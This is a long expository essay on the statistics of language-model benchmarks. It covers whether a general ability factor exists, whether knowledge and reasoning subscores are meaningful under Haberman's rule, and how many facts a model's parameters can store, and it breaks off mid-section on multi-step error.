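In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examines how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better at everything. He used the scores of 19 models on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval, and fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, and release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores.

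He then repeated the component analysis on the residuals, which measure how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which with five tests corresponds to a fall in the mean correlation from about 0.88 to 0.71. Models that did well for their date on one test therefore usually did well for their date on the others, so release date can't be the whole explanation.

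However, the remaining 77% isn't necessarily a general ability. Adjusting for date leaves in place any differences between models announced together, whatever their cause. For example, Anthropic announced Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together, although Haiku was by far the cheapest and Opus the most capable. The adjustment can also remove too much. If developers have been steadily improving one general ability, subtracting a straight-line trend removes that improvement.

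Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it explained 64% among four models on four of the tests. If four models' scores on four tests were random noise, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few scores often correlate by chance. The 64% therefore can't show that the general factor has weakened, or even that there is one among these models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

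He attaches more importance to a change in the direction of the first component's weights. It turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the 19-model analysis, which he connects with models relying on tools such as code interpreters for routine procedures. But two sets of weights only 6.4 degrees apart would rank the models almost identically. The change was also largely due to DeepSeek V3 alone, since removing it from the full sample turned the weights by 5.6 degrees.

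### A negative correlation that comes from arithmetic

Krakauer next removed the first component from the scores and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and the mean of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing a component that weights the tests nearly equally produces almost exactly this mean, whatever the tests measure.

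Suppose a model has standardised scores z₁, z₂, … z_K on K tests, and their mean is z̄. If the first component has equal weights, removing it leaves:

eᵢ = zᵢ − z̄

These residuals add up to zero for every model, so the variance of their sum is also zero. That variance consists of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. If v is the average variance and c the average covariance, then:

0 = Kv + K(K − 1)c, so c / v = −1 / (K − 1)

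When the residuals have similar variances, their mean correlation is approximately c/v, which is −0.25 for five tests. Equal weights would each be 1/√5, or 0.447. Krakauer's weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, so a mean correlation of about −0.25 was to be expected. With weights this close to equal, a model's five residuals sum to about zero, so one can be higher only if others are lower.

Individual pairs of tests can still be informative when their residual correlation is far from −0.25. The residual correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer concludes that there is one group of tests for reasoning and another for carrying out a procedure.

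Difficulty is a simpler explanation. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier pair. As models improve, scores on an easy test rise early and then level off, while scores on a hard test rise later. Scores on tests of similar difficulty would therefore stay correlated after a straight-line component is removed, even if a single ability determined every score.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. The analysis did not include model size, but the logarithm of the parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor. Kearns argues that this factor, like the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac, is largely a proxy for size.

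He therefore proposed a "structured capabilities" model that handles size separately. It has five abilities, each of which depends partly on the number of parameters, n:

ability = w × log n + a remainder specific to the model

A weighted sum of the five abilities, x, then determines the expected score on each part of the benchmark:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(α(x − β))

As in Epoch AI's index, σ is an S-shaped curve, α is its slope and β is the difficulty, but here the curve starts at the chance level, c, instead of zero.

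Under this model, no factor dominates, and the largest three account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the single large factor was an illusion created by leaving out size. However, he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding the curve was therefore enough to remove the dominant factor.

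A more direct check also suggests that size is only part of the explanation. Kearns predicted each score from parameter count and then correlated the residuals. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%. Much of the correlation therefore remains among models with the same number of parameters. Some of what remains may still come from scale, since two models with 7 billion parameters can have trained on very different amounts of text.

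Kearns also tested how well his model predicts scores that were not used to fit it. He left out one of the 19 parts at a time and estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the bottom 80% of scores on the missing part to work out how they related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the same procedure with principal components and 3.561 for parameter count alone.

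The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 parts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between the two averages came from a single part, temporal sequences. More informatively, both methods that used a language model's other scores had less than half the error of the method that used only its parameter count, which would be surprising if the scores had only size in common.

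Even a strong correlation between the general factor and model size wouldn't show that the factor is only a proxy for size. Taller people tend to have larger lungs, but lung capacity is still distinct from height. A model with more parameters can learn more during training, and what it learns could be one general ability or thousands of separate skills. Kearns acknowledges that his analysis is observational and can't establish causes.

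### Separating general and specific factors

Hardy and colleagues used models' individual answers from the same leaderboard, covering all six of its benchmarks. In their bifactor model, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

Here g is the model's level on the general factor and s is its level on the factor specific to that benchmark. The question's difficulty is b, and a₀ and a₁ determine how strongly the answer depends on g and s, respectively. Suppose a question has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0.5 and b = 1. A model with g = 1 and s = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Raising s to 1 increases this to 62%, and raising g to 2 instead increases it to 73%.

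They then estimated how each factor changes with model size, adjusting for the model's contributor and type of post-training. Each slope below is the change in the factor, on its own scale, associated with a tenfold increase in parameters. Reliability measures how stable the slope was on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Slope | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
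| Specific to MATH (hardest level) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following precise instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger models are better at BIG-Bench Hard, but the general factor accounts for their advantage, which is why the slope there is close to zero (−0.05). On MMLU-Pro, larger models gain more than the general factor predicts (a slope of 0.52), probably because they can store more facts. But that slope is much less certain than the one for the general factor. Reliability is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and its variance, so a reliability of 0.57 implies that the MMLU-Pro slope varied with a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with about 0.18 for the general factor.

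These results support a common source of variation that grows with model size and isn't tied to any one benchmark. They can't show that this source is a single ability, because the bifactor model assumes one general factor from the start, and Thomson's overlapping bonds would also produce one. A hierarchical model, in which the general factor affects answers only through narrower abilities, predicted held-out answers nearly as well. On an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and the bifactor model scored 0.95. The more flexible models could fit well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the factors are real abilities.

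The same regression gives some support to the view that developers improve skills separately. Models with the conversational format used in instruction tuning were 1.82 higher on the factor specific to IFEval, but 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR. If the tuning caused these differences, developers can raise a model's score for following instructions without improving much else.

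*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a similar pattern. It divides benchmark scores into eight factors, and on seven of them the best models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters and training that closely matched the skill. But the analysis used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread any general factor across them. The paper therefore can't rule out a general ability, though it does show that specialised training improves performance on the matching skill.

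### Who leads on the general factor?

Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group.

Ordinary noise is unlikely to account for so much change at the top. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve and disagreed equally throughout the table, a rank correlation of 0.86 would leave nearly half of the top 1% in place. At the bottom, 64% of the lowest 1% stayed there, so something probably affects the leading models in particular. They may have reached the top through tuning that raised their scores on one or two benchmarks, which would raise their averages but not their scores on the general factor.

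The method may also have moved some of them down. It estimates a model's general factor partly from the model's size, contributor and type of post-training, which pulls exceptional models towards the usual level for models of their kind. A small model that really was unusually capable would therefore lose places. The new order may not be correct, but first place on the average is poor evidence of having the most general ability.

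### What would tell the explanations apart

More correlations of the same kind won't settle whether a shared factor reflects a general ability. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds that the two can't be told apart statistically, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If two factors determine the expected scores on ten tests, those scores must all lie on a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible results. If there are more bonds than tests, the scores needn't. But noise moves actual scores off the surface even when there are only two factors, so the note offers this only as an idea for a test.

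Experiments would be more decisive. Researchers could make several copies of one model, train each copy on a different skill, and run all of them on a wide range of new, private tests. Differences between the copies' scores could not then come from size, earlier training or memorised questions. If there is one general ability and the training improves it, a copy trained on mathematics should also improve at reading and law, most of all on the tests with the highest loadings. If the skills are separate, only mathematics and closely related tasks should improve. Thomson's model predicts something in between, with larger gains on tests that share more elements with mathematics.

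Burnham suggests a test that doesn't require training a model. Someone could write a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has worked on and see whether models with high general scores also do well on it. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the leading models fail also attract more attention, so well-known benchmarks are a biased sample.

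The answer affects how far people can rely on an average score. If the shared factor reflects a general ability, a high average is good evidence that a model will also handle a task nobody trained it for. If the factor exists only because developers improve many skills at once, a high average mainly shows that the developer worked on the skills in the average, and scores will keep rising together only as long as developers keep working on all of them.

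## Can knowledge and reasoning be scored separately?

Testers often publish a knowledge score and a reasoning score beside the average. These names are accurate only if the knowledge questions mostly require recall and the reasoning questions mostly require a derivation. Each score should also contain information that the average doesn't.

### What the questions ask for

MMLU is usually treated as a knowledge test, and its question about the glucose transporter does test knowledge. But one of its elementary mathematics questions asks how many cans of paint a store has if it stocks 107 colours, with 25 cans of each. A model has to calculate the answer, 2,675, unless it has seen the question before.

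Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer MMLU twice, once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. They grouped MMLU's 57 subjects into 13 domains. Written reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics for all 15 models, by an average of 19 points. It also raised average accuracy by 11.5 points in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science. An MMLU score therefore combines subjects where written reasoning helps a lot and subjects where it doesn't help.

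A small gain can hide a lot of changed answers, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others:

gain = share wrong at first × share of those corrected − share right at first × share of those spoiled

Qwen 7B answered 67.8% of the questions correctly without written reasoning. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers, which added 11.8 points, and changed 11.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 7.7. The net gain was only about 4 points, although almost a fifth of its answers had switched between right and wrong.

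GPQA has the opposite problem, since testers often count it as a reasoning benchmark although it requires expert knowledge. Suppose a model is given a much easier question than the real ones: how much of a dose of technetium-99m, a radioactive tracer used in medical scans, remains after 24 hours? The model has to recall that the half-life is about six hours and then halve the dose four times, which leaves a sixteenth. If it gets this wrong, the score doesn't show whether it lacked the fact or made an arithmetic mistake.

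Researchers disagree about whether commonsense tests measure knowledge or reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts PIQA as reasoning, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it towards general knowledge in their AGI score. In the factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, HellaSwag belonged to the same factor as factual recall. One well-known PIQA question is about lifting an egg yolk with a squeezed plastic bottle. A model could answer it by working out that releasing the bottle creates suction, or by remembering a web page that described the trick.

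For many questions, whether they test recall or reasoning depends partly on what the model has seen in training, so no way of sorting them will be right for every model.

### Sorting 24 benchmarks into two groups

Wang and colleagues define knowledge retrieval as finding a fact and using it with little change, and reasoning as combining or transforming information, for example by calculating, comparing or tracking a sequence of events. They classified each benchmark by what most of its questions require, without using their own test results. They put eight benchmarks in the knowledge group, including several medical tests, a music quiz and SciQ, a set of school science questions. The other 16 went into the reasoning group.

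They acknowledge that many benchmarks require both knowledge and reasoning, and describe the groups as tendencies along a continuum. Some of the groupings are still debatable. QASC, another set of school science questions, is in the knowledge group, although its makers designed it to test whether a model can combine several facts. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are in the reasoning group, although both require a lot of specialist knowledge.

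The researchers tested 16 models with 2 billion to just over 30 billion parameters. The knowledge score is the mean of ten results, and the reasoning score is the mean of 20. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect made-up information in a text, supplies three of the ten knowledge results and therefore 30% of that score. Four of the 20 reasoning results come from different years of one mathematics competition, each with 30 problems.

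These weights matter because two models can get similar knowledge scores from very different results. The knowledge scores of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 3 12B are within three points of each other. But GPT-OSS-20B scored between 95% and 98% on the three parts of HaluEval and only 51.5% on SciQ, a test of school science, while Gemma 3 12B scored between 47% and 79% on HaluEval and 93.5% on SciQ. GPT-OSS-20B's SciQ score rose to 81% with a prompt to reason first, so its low score probably had more to do with how it answered than with what it knew.

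### When the right answer is "none of the above"

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by recognising the right option, without being able to recall or derive the answer. To see how much models rely on this, Wang and colleagues changed the answer options in SciQ and in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. In one version, they replaced the right option with "none of the above", which then became the correct choice. In the other, they kept the right option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one.

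They tested six models on both benchmarks, with and without a chain of thought, which gave 24 comparisons for each version. Adding the extra wrong option lowered accuracy by a median of 1.2 points, and the drop was statistically significant in only three comparisons. Replacing the right option lowered accuracy by a median of 34.6 points, and the drop was significant in all 24.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend on seeing the original answer among the options. A model that had calculated the answer to a MathQA problem, or recalled the answer to a SciQ question, should notice that it is missing. Their test therefore casts doubt on labeling MathQA a reasoning benchmark and SciQ a knowledge benchmark.

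But the drop may also come from a reluctance to choose "none of the above". A model that never chose it would lose no points when it was an extra wrong option, but would get every question wrong when it was the right answer. The results show a milder version of this pattern, so the comparison with the extra option can't rule this explanation out. Choosing "none of the above" also requires a model to be confident that every other option is wrong, while an ordinary question only requires it to find the most plausible one. Asking the same questions without any options would better test whether a model can produce the answer itself.

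### Looking for the difference inside the model

If a model processes knowledge and reasoning questions differently, the difference might be visible in its internal calculations. Wang and colleagues looked for such a difference in Qwen2.5-7B as it processed questions from all 24 benchmarks. One signal they used was sparsity, the share of numbers in the model's internal state that are close to zero.

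Sparsity in the early layers varied a good deal between benchmarks but didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.19). LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both had among the highest values, while the mathematics tests were in the middle.

The researchers then checked what else could explain the variation. Adjusting for question length hardly changed the order of the benchmarks. But when they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the old one, so the signal had depended largely on how the end of each question was formatted. The two groups still didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21).

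The researchers had more success with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct option from a model's internal state just before it answered. They tried this with three models and four benchmarks. On the two knowledge tests, SciQ and BioMixQA, the probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. On the two reasoning tests, LogiQA and MathQA, it did little better than that for Llama and OLMo. The knowledge and reasoning tests had originally used different prompts, so the researchers ran every benchmark with both prompts, and the gap remained.

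This is what we would expect if a model can look up a fact immediately but needs to write out a derivation. But each group has only two benchmarks, and SciQ is so easy that almost every model scored above 85% on it. For Qwen, the probe beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ, 22 on BioMixQA, 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, so the difference between the groups is small without SciQ. The LogiQA result also suggests that Qwen had partly worked out some answers before writing anything, which is a problem for Yang and colleagues because they treat a model's immediate answer as pure recall.

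### Do tests with the same name agree?

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds questions on a given topic or skill among about 70,000 benchmark items. They ranked eight models on an established test of a skill, then on the items the tool found for that skill. To allow for the small number of items, they also checked how well a sample of the same size from the established test reproduced the full test's ranking.

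The rankings agreed well for some skills and were partly reversed for others. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge were nearly the worst on related items from HellaSwag. The knowledge test includes a question about which gods are associated with a flying elephant. One of the HellaSwag items involves choosing the most plausible continuation of some advice on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which requires hardly any knowledge of the religion.

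Diddee and colleagues trace such reversals to differences in scoring, in what the test makers meant by the skill, and in whether an item requires recalling something or applying it. Under "solving puzzles", for example, one item is a question about a row of coloured objects, and another is a request for help from someone who has never done a crossword. People had judged the retrieved items to be at least partly relevant on average, but that standard can admit items that few people would use to test the skill, and part of the disagreement comes from such items.

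In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked the same question on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They also checked whether model rankings differed more between benchmarks with different labels than between benchmarks with the same label. For knowledge and reasoning, the rankings generally did not differ more.

The researchers then looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-out answers were correct, using either one ability shared by both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the labels mark different abilities, using separate abilities should improve predictions most when the two benchmarks have different labels.

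| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| One test of refusing harmful requests and one of wrongly refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

Two reasoning tests differed more from each other than a reasoning test did from a knowledge test. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference, since models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

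The study's test setup may have made knowledge and reasoning look more alike. On many benchmarks, the researchers told models to reply with only a number or a label, which discourages them from writing out their reasoning. They also left out four benchmarks with open answers and exact marking, the usual format for mathematics, because of formatting problems. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so differences in general ability would have dominated most comparisons. Desai and colleagues say their comparison of labels doesn't account for general ability.

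They also found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject label. This analysis didn't include the knowledge tests, but it suggests that some of the gap between a multiple-choice knowledge score and a reasoning score based on written answers may come from the format.

### Haberman's rule

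Educational testers have faced the same problem for much longer. Students and schools want separate marks for algebra and geometry, or for facts and understanding, but these marks often add little except noise to the total score. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005), Shelby Haberman of the Educational Testing Service proposed a way to decide when a subscore is worth reporting.

Haberman's rule is to report a subscore only if it estimates a person's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over endlessly many equivalent versions of that part of the test. The total score can also estimate it because people who do well overall tend to do well on each part.

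To compare the two, we start by predicting that everyone's true subscore is the average. Using a score that has a correlation of ρ with the true subscore reduces the mean squared error of this prediction by a fraction ρ². For the subscore itself, this fraction is equal to its reliability, the correlation we would expect between two equivalent versions of the test. For the total, we also have to allow for noise in the total:

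reduction from the subscore = reliability of the subscore

reduction from the total = (true correlation)² × reliability of the total

The true correlation is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, with the noise in both removed.

Suppose a reasoning subscore has a reliability of 0.80 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If the true correlation is 0.95, the total reduces the error by 0.95² × 0.95, or 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the subscore. The total is then a better estimate of a model's true reasoning score, and the subscore isn't worth reporting. If the true correlation is 0.85, the total reduces the error by only 0.69, and the subscore is worth reporting. The total and the subscore reduce the error equally at a true correlation of about 0.92.

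Many published subscores fail. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a survey of 25 educational tests, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. A simulation suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores.

They also give the figures for an exam for future primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each subject. The table shows how far each estimate reduces the error:

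| Subject | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. But the last column shows that a weighted combination of the subscore and the total is better than either alone, even in subjects that fail, so a failed subscore can still contain some information that the total doesn't.

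One imaginary candidate scored 12 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, and slightly below average overall. Her mathematics score alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, her total score gives 18.3, and the two together give 14.4. The combined estimate implies that her poor mathematics result was mostly real and partly bad luck.

### Facts and understanding in a student exam

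In *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education*, Meijer, Boevé and colleagues (2017) applied the rule to a distinction close to the one between knowledge and reasoning. They divided a psychology exam taken by 319 students into 14 questions on facts and 20 on understanding concepts. The two subscores correlated at only 0.54, which makes them look like measures of quite different abilities.

But the subscores were also noisy, with reliabilities of 0.52 for facts and 0.58 for understanding. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities removes the effect of the noise:

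true correlation = 0.54 / √(0.52 × 0.58) = 0.98

As far as the exam results show, the students who knew the facts were almost exactly the ones who understood the concepts. Neither subscore met the criterion. The paper gives 0.80 for the reduction in error from using the total score, but that can't be right, because it exceeds the total's own reliability of 0.71. Recalculating from the published correlations gives about 0.70, still well above the subscores' 0.52 and 0.58.

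Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated exams:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × true correlation with the rest of the test

Under the shortcut, a subscore is worth reporting if its value is above 1. The values for the psychology exam are about 0.76 for facts and 0.79 for understanding, so neither subscore is worth reporting, which agrees with the full calculation.

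### Would language models' subscores pass?

No published study appears to have applied Haberman's rule to language models, although subscores are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records scores for parts of the task in 363 of its 454 entries.

A rough calculation suggests the result would depend on which models we compare. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a score is at most about 1.4 points. In a large group of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is about 0.995. The total could estimate the true GSM8K score better than the subscore does only if its true correlation with GSM8K were above 0.997, so the subscore would almost certainly pass.

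GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Among leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, its reliability is only about 0.50. A total score with a reliability of 0.90 and a true correlation of 0.80 with the subscore would reduce the mean squared error in estimating a model's true subscore by about 58%, compared with about 50% for the subscore itself, so the subscore would not be worth reporting separately. It may still be worth reporting in a table of several hundred models, where scores vary more, but not in a comparison of the best five.

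A subscore that passes Haberman's rule adds information, but it may still have the wrong name. The rule counts everything that a test measures consistently as part of the true subscore, including the effects of its format. If a "knowledge" test always cut off the answers of wordy models, its scores would be reliable and quite different from the total, so they would pass easily. To find out what a subscore measures, we have to look at the questions and the marking.

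Some researchers already combine scores in a similar way to the weighted estimate for the teachers' exam. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate a model's accuracy on a topic from its answers on that topic and its results on others, and find this consistently more precise than using either alone. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that scores in MMLU's different domains are highly correlated across 3,966 models, and argues that scoring each domain separately therefore wastes information from the others.

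Using a model's other scores to help estimate each subscore makes unusual models harder to find, because it pulls the subscore towards what is typical for a model with those results. If a model is very good at recalling facts but poor at reasoning, the combined estimates will make it look more balanced than it is. This effect is small when each subscore comes from thousands of questions, but large when it comes from a few dozen.

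### Can a rough label still be useful?

Labeling benchmarks as tests of "knowledge" or "reasoning" can be useful even if the labels are inexact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, points out that a benchmark may respond to a meaningful change in a model even if it is unsuitable as a broad measure of capability. If a model's GSM8K score rises and its TriviaQA score falls after it is trained on mathematics, the developer has learned something about the effect of that training, whether or not GSM8K measures reasoning in general.

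Scores in Wang and colleagues' two rough groups also differ in ways that fit the groups' names. Knowledge scores rose more consistently with model size, and chain of thought mainly raised reasoning scores. We wouldn't expect either pattern if the labels were arbitrary, though format differences between the groups may have contributed to both.

The labels are riskier when people use them to choose a model for a new task. A high knowledge score could depend as much on a test of spotting made-up text as on medical questions, but a hospital might reasonably take it to mean that the model knows a lot of medicine. Testers could prevent some of these mistakes by naming subscores after their questions, such as "medical exam questions" or "school mathematics". People are less likely to assume that a model can reason about a legal case if its high score is labelled "school mathematics" rather than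 "reasoning".

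## Why do knowledge and reasoning scores come apart?

A model can't work out the year a bridge opened, so unless it can look the year up, it has to have the answer in its parameters or guess. But a model that has learned a method such as long division can use it on any number of problems. This difference explains much of the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores, though the gap also depends on how developers train, build and prompt the model.

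### How many facts fit in a model?

Storing a fact that could have any of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a fact with 1,024 such values needs 10 bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a founding year. Even if we know the year lies between 1500 and 2025, we need about 9 more bits to identify it.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on biographies of invented people. They drew each birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so the models couldn't guess one from another and the researchers knew exactly how much there was to learn. Models that had seen each fact about 1,000 times stored 2 bits per parameter, across many model sizes and shapes, while those that had seen each fact only 100 times stored 1 bit.

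At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. One of these biographies contains about 47 bits: 16 for the birth date, 8 each for the city, university and employer, and 7 for the major. The model can therefore store the biographies of a little over 40 million people.

Other experiments give different figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured by how much the trained model helped to compress the strings. This measure counts all information about the training data, including any that a question couldn't bring out. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

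| Experiment | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Limit for one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 MB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 MB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 100 MB |

The experiments on biographies are the closest match to what a knowledge score measures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) still cites 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter as the main estimates. In all these experiments, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which matters more than the exact figure.

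A real model will store fewer facts than this, since its parameters also have to hold grammar and methods, and most facts don't appear 1,000 times in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth if each appeared 100 times, but fell much less if each appeared 1,000 times. Compressing a finished model can also reduce its capacity. Storing each parameter in 8 bits didn't, but storing it in 4 bits, as people often do to fit a model on a phone or laptop, cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

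Even so, lack of space can't directly explain a low MMLU score. If each of the test's about 14,000 questions depended on a separate 50-bit fact, those facts would take up 0.7 million bits, a tiny part of what a one-billion-parameter model can hold. But the developer doesn't know (or shouldn't know) which facts the test covers, so the model has to store them along with everything else. Space therefore matters most on tests of obscure facts, which a small model is likely to lack room for.

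Li tested this on real models with 1,400 factual questions, from easy to very obscure, later reduced to 1,311. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance in scores. However, Li had sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size and dropped any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, so part of the link between size and score is built into the test. Size still explained 90% of the variance on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li didn't select this way, but only ten models had scores.

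The clearest counterexample comes from *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a set of 938 factual questions about Korean culture. Within each model family, larger models generally answered more questions correctly. But a Korean model with 14 billion parameters got 31.6% right, while Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion got 15.6%. Among the largest models from each family, the same Llama model ranked first on the English SimpleQA and the Korean model ranked eighth. The number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, but the training text determines which facts it stores, and any test covers only some of them.

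### More parameters or more data?

The storage experiments don't say whether reasoning needs less space. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared the two more directly by asking how a developer should divide a fixed budget between model size and training text. The amount of calculation needed for training is roughly:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

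They trained models at nine compute budgets. The smallest, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. The largest was 500 times as big. At each budget, they trained models of different sizes, ranging from 40 million to 8 billion parameters across all nine, and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. They then fitted a curve to find the best model size for each of 19 datasets, and compared it with the size given by a formula from Meta's Llama 3 project for text in general.

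Models performed best on every knowledge dataset with more parameters than the formula recommends, and on every code dataset with fewer parameters and more data. The knowledge datasets included SQuAD with its passages removed, so the model had to answer from memory. Roberts and colleagues looked for the pattern in about half the datasets and then confirmed it in the others, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

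The study uses code as a proxy for reasoning because the researchers wanted to avoid defining reasoning. The proxy is imperfect, since programming also requires remembering the names of functions. Tests that covered more programming languages, including rarer ones, favoured larger models than tests of Python alone did, which suggests that the code score also depends partly on stored knowledge.

The mix of training text could also explain the result. About 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code, so the models had more facts to store than code to learn. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%. Increasing either share raised the best model size for the corresponding skill, so the original mix had exaggerated the difference. But when the shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for knowledge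 than for code, and it also rose faster for knowledge as the share of factual text increased.

This check was feasible only at the smallest budget. Knowledge questions also favored larger models most strongly at low budgets, so we can't assume the gap is as wide in today's large models. For small models, though, this is probably the best evidence that knowledge and at least one kind of reasoning require different things from training.

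It also suggests that training a small model for a long time would help its coding more than its recall of facts. Such training has become common because small models are cheap to run. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 in the first example above, and the pattern may not hold at that scale.

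Reasoning can still improve with size. The study compares ways of spending a fixed budget, while developers often increase the budget too. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) tested two model families on mathematics, science and programming. Qwen3-32B scored 6.4 points higher than Qwen3-8B on average, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 7.4 points higher than GPT-OSS-20B.

### Small errors multiply

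Multi-step problems also magnify small differences between models. If a problem has n steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p regardless of how it did on the others, its chance of getting them all right is:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

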